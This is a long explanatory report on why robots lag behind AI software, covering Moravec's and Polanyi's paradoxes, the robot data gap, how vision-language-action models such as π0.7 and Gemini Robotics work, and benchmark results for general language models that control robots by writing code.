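A robotics company has since found some evidence that physical skill needs large models. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) soon stopped benefiting from more robot data, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Language researchers had seen a similar stall in models with only about 10 million parameters. The company links this difference to Moravec's paradox, though the two kinds of training differ too much for the ratio to mean much. Seven billion parameters is also small for a language model, so a threshold at that level would not hold robots back for long.

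### Knowing more than we can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you probably could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this idea to automation and called it Polanyi's paradox. A programmer who has to write down every rule cannot automate a skill whose rules nobody can state. No book explains how to tie a shoelace in enough detail for a machine to follow, as textbooks do for algebra.

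This explanation divides tasks differently from Moravec's. A manager's judgement is tacit too, so Autor expected jobs that rely on intuition and persuasion to resist automation along with manual ones. He expected routine work in offices and factories to be automated first.

The tacit knowledge explanation also implies that machines should overcome the barrier once they can learn from examples. Strong Go players often cannot explain their moves, yet in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Tacit knowledge therefore explains why hand-written programs like the Stanford Cart's did badly at vision, but not why robots still struggle now that they too learn from examples, unless they have too few.

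### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they do. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the biggest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take about 114,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

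To learn, a robot needs video matched with the movements it made. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. Many people and robots had collected it in under a year. At that rate, robots would take about 100,000 years to get as much data as language models have. He did not mean this as a forecast, and he accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. To collect data faster, he wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, so that they can gather data while working. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages.

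The data explanation also fits the contrast between running and laundry. Robots can practise walking, and even backflips, in simulation. But simulators cannot accurately reproduce the friction and tiny deformations that occur when a gripper touches an object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

The gap has shrunk quickly since Goldberg wrote. By November 2025 Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Generalist AI says its next model learned from half a million hours. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has a million hours of recordings of people doing tasks while sensors track their heads and hands. That is 114 years, which would cut the ratio from 100,000:1 to less than 1,000:1.

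But these hours are not all equivalent. Nvidia's recordings contain no data on the forces in a robot's joints or on touch, whose absence worries Brooks. At 10,000 hours a week, 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years to collect. Either companies will have to keep speeding up collection, or robots will have to learn from much less data than language models did. Generalist AI declared in 2025 that data no longer limited robotics, but eight months later Xiaomi (2026), introducing its own robot model, named scarce data as the main thing that had held such models back.

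Roboticists also disagree about whether data will solve their field's problems. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate on this question in Atlanta in May 2025. Russ Tedrake of MIT argued that data is critical and described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL replied that physical tasks vary endlessly, and that more data without an underlying structure could produce brittle systems. Even Tedrake said that solving robotics might take decades.

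### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is a general pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and see whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. Researchers instead think mostly about tasks where people and machines differ. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because these are dull. They tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because nobody makes progress on them.

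A made-up example shows how this could make the paradox appear even if the tasks had no such pattern. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four boxes below. People and machines differ on 50 of them. Researchers study 40 of those 50, but only four of the 50 on which people and machines agree.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses: 2 of 25 studied | Football: 20 of 25 studied |
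| **Hard for people** | Searching the web: 20 of 25 studied | Predicting share prices: 2 of 25 studied |

Across all 100 tasks, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. Half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for machines, and so are half of those that people find hard. But among the 44 tasks that researchers study, 20 of the 22 that people find easy are hard for machines, and the correlation is −0.82.

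This shows only that selection could have produced the pattern. Nobody can list every possible task, so it is not clear what the true correlation would be. Moravec's original claim was also narrower. It compared reasoning with perception and movement, and researchers had worked hard on both but made much less progress on perception and movement. The claim that weak robotics limits AI's power also does not depend on an average over all tasks, because an AI that cannot repair a power line has the same problem however many dull tasks are easy for both humans and machines.

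Narayanan's argument is stronger against the paradox as a way of forecasting. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made computers much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* was published, but researchers still needed powerful graphics chips and the idea of using them for AI. A skill can therefore stay hard for decades and then become much easier within a year or two. The example also fits Moravec's own argument about computing power fairly well.

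### Reasoning and robots in 2026

Narayanan thinks the paradox has also misled people about reasoning. Early programs such as STRIPS reasoned well only in closed worlds with fixed rules, whereas law and science require common sense. He suspects that human reasoning depends on much older abilities, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn. He considers AI that can replace human experts in open-ended fields, including scientific research, "still very much unsolved".

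That now looks too pessimistic for mathematical research, given Claude's part in the Riemann proof. But the proof also supports Narayanan's suggestion that AI reasons best where something can check its answers quickly and accurately. Lean does this for mathematics, and lawyers have nothing like it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional work that matches industry standards, but producing a document to that standard is a smaller achievement than replacing the person who decides what it should argue.

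His warning about robotics has held up better. He called it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly because robotics is hard, since a breakthrough could come at any time. On 1 September 2026 Newman wrote that virtually all visible AI progress was in work done inside a computer. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that was unexpectedly good at controlling robots, according to Williams (2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

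Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

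A jump this sudden is hard to explain if the cause is a billion years of evolution. It also complicates Goldberg's argument, because general-purpose models overtook systems designed for robots long before anyone had collected 100,000 years of robot data. Skills learned elsewhere can apparently replace some of that data. But all four explanations mainly concern how a robot decides what to do. A better model will not stop touch sensors from wearing out, so the gap could close quickly in software but slowly in hardware.

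### Does intelligence need a body?

Brooks's early work suggests a deeper reason to expect trouble: a system without a body lacks something essential to intelligence. Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California reject this in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). They distinguish embodiment, a physical presence in the world, from grounding, a consistent link that gives symbols meaning by connecting them to something outside them. A body provides both, but a digital environment that responds to what a program does can also provide grounding.

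They define intelligence by four properties drawn from five published definitions: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Prediction does not need grounding, because language models predict text from statistical patterns alone. Motivation needs a way to tell good states from bad ones, which external feedback can supply. To understand causes, a system has to act and observe the results, which a program can do on the internet. Learning from experience combines external feedback with trial and error, which is how programs mastered chess and Go without a body.

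The conclusion depends heavily on the definition, since none of the four properties mentions the physical world. Someone who counts catching a falling cup as intelligence will not accept the conclusion. Ma and Narayanan reply that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition if its environment is not physical. They add that a system could in principle learn this intuition from images and sound, but concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expected intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich digital environment is hard to build. The Riemann proof makes that expectation look doubtful.

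To show what an intelligence without a body could do, they imagine a language model that has to earn money online. It writes its own tools, sells software and data processing, and compares how much each kind of work pays. A cooperative person follows instructions to transfer the money and pass the identity checks. The example supports their claim about intelligence because the model does all the thinking. However, the model can't collect its pay without someone who has a legal identity and a reason to cooperate.

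## How robot foundation models work and what they have shown, 2023 to 2026

Until about 2021, robots used large AI models only to recognise objects and interpret instructions, while hand-written programs controlled their movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers then combined these jobs in single models. A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on many robots and tasks and can then adapt to new ones. The best known are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They are an attempt to give robots the same strengths as language models, which already had broad knowledge from the internet and skill learned from huge numbers of examples.

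### From camera images to movement

π0.7 (the first character is the Greek letter pi) is a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe its workings in unusual detail.

Suppose a two-armed robot has to peel vegetables. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, which help it keep track of what has already happened. The other inputs are the robot's joint angles and a written prompt that names the task ("peel vegetables") and the next step ("pick up the peeler").

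A vision-language model then converts the images and text into lists of numbers that represent their content. It has 4 billion parameters and started as Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on images and text, so it could distinguish a peeler from a spoon before it was trained on any robot data.

A smaller network, called the action expert, uses those numbers to produce an action chunk, which is a list of the next 50 positions for every joint and gripper. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots work through 50 positions a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. A simple controller drives the motors towards each position in turn.

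The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 positions before it switches to a new chunk based on newer camera images. This lets the model correct the robot's course every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with every ten to fifteen minutes on the Stanford Cart. Computing a chunk takes time, so the developers simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training to teach the model to join successive chunks smoothly.

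Other robots act for longer between observations. In *CLIFT* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid running one of Google DeepMind's models finishes each 1.6-second chunk of actions before the model plans again. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so it could be on the floor for a second before the model responded. π0.7 also receives no input from touch sensors. If a shirt starts to slip from the gripper, the model can respond only once the slip shows up in an image or in the position of a joint. Brooks worries about this missing information, which faster computers would not supply.

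### Two ways to output a movement

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2023, produced movements the way a language model produces words. Its designers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves left or right, into 256 numbered steps. If the hand could move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres. A whole movement consisted of eight numbers: six for changes in the hand's position and angle, one for the gripper, and one to signal that the task was finished.

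Because the model handled these numbers as text, the team could train it on robot recordings and internet data together. But the largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was slow, producing only one to three movements a second. A one-second chunk for two six-jointed arms with grippers contains 700 numbers (14 at each of 50 steps), and a model that generates them one after another would be far too slow to keep up with the robot.

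π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024, generates the whole chunk at once. The obvious way to do this is to train a network to predict the average of what people did in the same situation, but averages can be disastrous. If half the demonstrators moved the robot's hand to the left of a glass and half to the right, the average path goes straight into the glass.

Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. During training, a program takes a chunk *a* from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise *ε*, and blends them:

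a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to the real demonstration at 1. The network receives the blend and has to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, which is a − ε. Training adjusts the network to make this error as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(a^τ, τ, o, c) − (a − ε)‖²

Here v_θ is the network's prediction and θ stands for its parameters. The observation o contains the images and joint angles, and c is the prompt. E means the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

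For example, suppose a single joint has a demonstrated position of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the blend is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 of τ gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the demonstrated position.

When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim for. The network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. π0.7 takes five:

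a^(τ+0.2) = a^τ + 0.2 × v_θ(a^τ, τ, o, c)

In the example of the glass, the first step points towards the middle, because both routes are still possible. As the noise is removed, the partly formed movement starts to resemble one route more than the other, and later steps bring it fully onto that route. The hand ends up going to one side or the other, depending on the random starting point.

Newer models combine the two methods. Physical Intelligence trains the vision-language part of π0.7 to predict compressed action tokens, much as RT-2 did, because this training is more stable. The action expert learns by flow matching, and its training errors do not change the vision-language part. Only the action expert's output reaches the motors.

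### From office kitchens to unfamiliar homes

RT-2's main result was that training on internet data could help a robot. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, RT-1, which lacked that training. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. It could apply the movements in its robot data, such as picking things up and moving them, to a wider range of objects, but it learned no new movements from the internet data.

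That data came from a single type of robot. In October 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. A model trained on this data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the models individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. This was early evidence that data from other types of robot could improve a robot's performance, although most of the robots were arms with simple grippers.

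π0 applied the same idea to longer and more delicate work. Physical Intelligence trained it on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot set-ups, then gave it further training on difficult tasks such as folding laundry and assembling boxes. Its successor π0.5, released in April 2025, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data showed mobile robots doing housework, in roughly 100 homes. The rest came from other robots, from internet images and from people who told a robot what to do step by step.

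π0 and π0.5 mostly imitated people, so they had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. With π*0.6, in November 2025, Physical Intelligence let the robots practise. An operator took over when a robot was about to fail, and a second model estimated how much longer each attempt would take to succeed. The training then marked actions as good if they improved on that estimate, and at work the robot asked for good actions only. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It required separate practice for each task, however, which is a slow way to build a general-purpose robot.

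### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence designed π0.7 to combine these specialised skills in one model. Its training data includes recordings of the π*0.6 robots practising, along with failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. A model that imitated all of this would perform at a mediocre level, so the developers labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies a fast attempt with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes.

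To test whether the labels mattered, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed. They then trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the data or on all of it. The models with labels kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, whereas those without could get worse. This helps companies short of data, because they can train on recordings they would once have thrown away.

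The single π0.7 model roughly matched the separate π*0.6 models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it completed more boxes and laundry per hour. Because π0.7 was trained partly on recordings from those models, the result shows that one model can hold many practised skills, but not that a robot can learn them without practice.

In the most striking test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier than the light arms on which Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data. Nobody had recorded any laundry folding on the UR5e pair. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms. People using the light arms had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth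 from directly above, which suited the larger arms better.

The comparison is limited because the operators were on their first attempts and would probably have improved with practice. π0.7 also used a separate image generator, which produced pictures of how the cloth and grippers should look a few seconds later. Even so, the result is an advance on RT-2, which could recognise new objects but not work out a new way to hold them.

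π0.7 could also learn a longer task from spoken-style instructions. No one had collected robot data on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the model could not do it when given only the overall goal. A person coached it with steps such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of the coaching to train a planner that issued the steps itself, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person. The coach never had to control the arms. An AI that can give good instructions could in principle do the coaching, which would remove one of the more expensive uses of human time.

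According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% on tasks in the training data and about 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also acknowledge that with so much data it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new, and similar appliances had appeared in human videos and in other laboratories' recordings. All the robots had two-fingered grippers, and the company that built the model ran the tests. Several tests took place in kitchens and bedrooms new to the model, but a short test in a home is much less demanding than months of daily work there.

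### Gemini Robotics and whole-body control

Google DeepMind's main line of robot models began with Gemini Robotics in March 2025. The first version ran a large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot's computer, with about a quarter of a second between an image and the resulting movement. Training on 100 or fewer demonstrations per task raised its success rate above 70% on seven of eight short tasks.

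Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports how far robots running the next version of the model got through their tasks on average, where 1 means that they finished. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. Moravec's paradox still describes this pattern well, since the model coped much better with a new scene than with a new movement.

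In July 2026 Google DeepMind went from controlling robots' upper bodies to controlling their whole bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid, Apollo 2, that walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks lasting several minutes, gives the VLA one step at a time and checks whether each step has worked. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model's estimates of when an event happened in a video are off by an average of 0.96 seconds, an error small enough for deciding that a drawer is open but too large for catching a falling cup.

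Some humanoids add another layer below the VLA. In *CLIFT*, the VLA sets target angles for the arms and hands, but only a walking speed and facing direction for the legs. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, keeps the robot balanced. The result is close to the three-layer architecture of the 1990s, with a slow planner at the top and fast reactions at the bottom, except that the layers now learn most of what engineers used to write by hand.

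Google DeepMind published success rates by task for Gemini Robotics 2. The figures in this table come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and, for precise insertion, eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo humanoid | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
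| Apollo humanoid | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
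| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

eesel AI concludes that the extra joints in the hand led to worse results on fine work. That may be right, but the hands and grippers did different tasks, so the table cannot show that a gripper would have sealed the bag. The two light-bulb results make a better comparison, because the hand and the object are the same. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread before it turns, and people do this largely by touch. Taking a bulb out requires no such alignment.

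Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model and next-generation gene prediction*, reports that Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and that its success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the task. It also worked 20–30% faster than the July version and packed car parts in a trial at Mercedes-Benz. The product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity" with 22-jointed hands. That is hard to reconcile with a success rate as low as 30%, unless the weakest results all came from other kinds of work.

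In July, Parada said the company was still working towards human-level dexterity and that its robots needed to move faster. A speed gain of 20–30% in under four months would be large if it continued, but two releases are too few to establish a trend.

### Where the training data comes from

Robot developers draw on four main sources of data, and each leaves something out.

Teleoperation comes closest to the data a robot needs, because it records images together with the exact commands that moved the joints. It is also the most expensive method, since each hour of data takes at least an hour of a skilled person's time. Companies have still collected a lot of it. Xiaomi trained its 2026 model on more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, about ten times as much as π0 had two years earlier.

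People can record themselves far more cheaply, by wearing a camera while they work. *HuGe* (2026) trains humanoids mainly on such first-person recordings and uses robot data to adapt what they learn to their own bodies. But a video of a hand contains no commands for a robot's motors. Researchers have to estimate the hand's movements from the images and convert them for a body with different joints, and they still don't know how much force the hand applied.

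Simulation is cheap too, but it still helps robots much more with walking than with handling objects.

The last source of training data is the robots' own experience, including their failures. This data matches the robots' cameras, joints and commands, and it grows as companies put more robots to work. But a robot that fails at nearly everything produces little worth copying, so this source becomes useful only after the other sources have made the robot fairly competent.

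Counting hours of robot data can also be misleading, because variety matters too. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. Ten thousand more hours of towel folding may therefore help a robot with new tasks less than a few hundred hours of unfamiliar chores. Goldberg's estimate of a 100,000-year data gap does not account for variety.

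Computing power seems to be less of a constraint. Epoch AI found that training the largest robotic manipulation models had taken about 1% as much computing power as training frontier AI models. The companies behind the frontier models could afford to train much larger robot models, so robot models are probably small because these companies do not yet have enough suitable data to make the extra size worthwhile. Larger models also take longer to produce each movement, and robots need the next one within a fraction of a second. If either problem eased, developers could use roughly a hundred times as much computing power for training with computers that already exist. This is a reason to take the possibility of sudden progress seriously, even if today's success rates seem unimpressive.

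### The embodiment gap

A model that works on one robot does not automatically work on another. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) use the term embodiment gap for the distance between what robots can share, such as a model or a dataset, and what a particular robot can carry out. They argue that a success rate does not show this gap. Two systems may both succeed 80% of the time even though one needed an afternoon of adjustment and the other months.

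The survey divides the remaining work into four stages. First, engineers have to connect a general plan to skills the robot has. Second, they have to match the model's output to the robot's controls, because the same command can produce different movements on different machines. Third, they have to handle physical contact. The instruction to lift a cup is the same for a hand with two fingers or three, but the grip and forces differ. Finally, the robot has to stop safely when something goes wrong, and then recover.

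Developers have made the second stage much faster. Parada reports that a smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports success rates of 53.3% on one unfamiliar robot, the SO101, and 75.6% on another made by Dexmate, up from 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. This is a large improvement for a few hours of data, but even failing at about a quarter of tasks would be unacceptable in a human worker. The card also lists weaknesses with unfamiliar tasks and with robots that have many joints.

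The embodiment gap complicates the idea that AI will build the robots it lacks, because each new design would need its own adaptation and testing. But π0.7's shirt folding suggests that a company could collect data on cheap, light arms and transfer the skill to heavy industrial ones, where demonstrations cost more. If that works widely, adapting each new design will cost less.

Safe stopping and recovery have received the least attention. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 methods, or groups of related methods, by the stage at which most of the work remained, and put none in the final stage, safe stopping and recovery. They take this to mean that researchers have not yet made it a central goal, not that the problem is solved. The sorting involved a good deal of judgement, since the three researchers who independently assigned the stages all agreed on only ten of the 21. In some borderline cases,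 they also chose the stage whose work had to come first, which favours the earlier stages.

ER 2, the planning model in Gemini Robotics 2, is a step towards filling this gap, because it can retry a failed step and stop the robot when a person comes too close. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36% of 20-step jobs. If it could also correct four out of every five mistakes, it would finish about 82%, even with no improvement in its hands.

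## General language models that control robots by writing code

Gemini Robotics uses a VLA to move the robot, but since September 2026 researchers have often left out the VLA and let a general language model control the arms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 do this best, though both are better known for writing software.

### Look, write a program, check, try again

Researchers were using language models to direct robots before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but Williams notes that other software had to turn a step like "pick up a rag" into movement. In *Code as Policies* (2022), a language model wrote short programs that used the output of the robot's vision software and called the robot's ready-made movements.

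Current systems write code, run it and revise it in a loop. One task in *HexaShell* (2026), which connects language models to robots, is to press two red buttons as many times as some number cards show, then press a blue button to confirm. A model can read the cards in the camera images, locate the buttons, and write a program that lowers and raises the gripper the right number of times. After running the program, the model checks new images, and if the gripper missed, it changes the program and tries again. People still supply much of the know-how. HexaShell's instructions run to 35,000 characters, and a third of that is advice on moving, grasping and using two arms together.

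In some tests, the model gives the robot one target at a time instead of writing a program. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model specified a position, angle and opening for one or both grippers. Conventional software calculated how to bend the joints, and the model then received three new images and a note of how far the gripper was from the target.

With either method, the model chooses where the gripper should go, and ordinary geometry is used to calculate the movement. A VLA instead learns from recordings to turn images directly into movement. The general model needs no recordings from the robot, and it can reason about its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reversed the robot's coordinate axes without explaining the change. GPT-6 Astra still picked up the object in four of eight scenes it had solved before, and in one it wrote that it had confused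 forward and back.

### The puppeteer and the delay

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks this could change how quickly robots improve. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes the language model as the "puppeteer of a robot body". At present, engineers usually adapt a model to each type of robot and run it on the machine, which is slow work. A puppeteer model runs in a data centre and needs only access to the robot's sensors and motors, so it could use any robot with an internet connection as a tool, without new hardware. Isola argues that this could spread intelligence to many robots, though robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He also warns that hackers could exploit the same connection.

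Brooks's argument that hardware takes decades to spread would not apply to this kind of improvement, because the robots are already in place. The slow spread of hardware would still limit how many robots there are.

Delay is the main weakness. The model takes time to compute each command, and images and commands have to travel over the internet. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds between movements, far longer than π0.7 goes between corrections. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, and that a robot would probably need its own small model in case the connection failed.

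Simulated tests can hide this problem. In *Claude Plays Robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic paused the simulator between calls to the models, which would otherwise have reacted too slowly. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) also stops the simulated world while the model reasons. A high score in such a test shows that the model chose good movements, but not that it could have chosen them in time.

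### What odds of 100 to 1 mean

The ranking that puts two language models ahead of every dedicated robot model comes from Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models and so benefits from interest in its rankings. Its Robot Intelligence Index combines results from several benchmarks into one rating for each system. As with chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of beating a rival:

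odds = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400)

R₁ and R₂ are the two systems' ratings. π0, the best system in the index in October 2024, rates about 1250, and GPT-6.2 Astra rates 2051. The difference is about 800 points, or two steps of 400, so the odds favor GPT-6.2 Astra by 10², or about 100 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 comes second, with odds of about 50 to 1 over π0.

These are the odds that one system will outscore another on the same benchmark, not success rates. A system can almost always outscore another and still fail most of its tasks, for example if it finishes 10% of them and the other finishes 1%.

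On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model fully succeeds in one in ten attempts. Including the failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

### Good at equations, bad at towers

The benchmark papers show more clearly what these models can do. *RoboDojo* (2026) sets 42 tasks for a two-armed robot in simulation and 18 for real robots. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the RoboDojo team, tested GPT-6 Astra on the simulated tasks in 2,100 trials. It succeeded in 22.5% of them, while the best of the 40 publicly listed robot policies managed 19.3%. Unlike the robot policies, the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring.

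The average hides a sharp split:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

In another task, which used mahjong tiles, Astra could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, while one robot policy succeeded 90% of the time. This is an example of Moravec's paradox within a single task. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

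Two months later the simulated scores were much higher. In *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, published by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 易 (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had a success rate of 64.9% on the same 42 tasks. In July, the models that Berman and colleagues tested had fully completed at most 5.5% of the trials in a different set of 40 simulated tasks.

Results on real robots have improved too, from a lower base. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six RoboDojo tasks with a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. Most of the team work at Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI models and robots (Y Combinator, *Robocurve*). The best models scored 45–48%, which includes credit for partial progress, but they seldom finished a task. These scores call for some caution because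 GPT-6 Astra graded every trial from video, including its own.

The models could usually work out what to do next. When they failed, they had usually run out of actions or made a mistake they could not undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. They also had no sense of touch. When they stacked bowls, the walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught a bowl or closed on nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check whether it held a bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding.

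Those tests predate the November models. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF later ran GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with real arms, 30 times each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. After the results came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised its performance in robotics. XDOF's test is better evidence of an advance than the simulated scores, because real objects can keep moving while the model computes its next action.

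### Extrapolating from three months

Playground calculates that the leading system's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. It projects that the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks if the faster pace lasts another year, and about a quarter of them at the slower pace. In the faster case, the money and time spent per completed task would fall to about $12 and three minutes, simply because fewer attempts would fail.

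There is little evidence for the faster trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top rating by 281 points in eight days in November, about three-quarters of the gain since the start of September. Two releases from two companies could be the start of a trend or a single jump. Doubling every five weeks for a year would also multiply the odds about 1,350 times, to roughly 140,000 to 1 against π0, far beyond any odds the index has measured.

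The forecast is also sensitive to the pace of progress. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81. If progress were half as fast, the odds would be multiplied by nine, and the system would finish about half the tasks. A range from a quarter to nine-tenths therefore reflects the evidence more fairly than the upper figure alone.

Leet and colleagues found a similar trend in their own scores, which doubled every 54 days between July and October. But a score cannot exceed 100%, so a model at 48% can double its score only once more. The remaining gains may also be the hardest. One of the six tasks was to stand bottles upright, which required awkward angles near the limit of the arm's reach. The models stood up one bottle in six of 180 trials and never stood up two.

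### General ability or training for robots?

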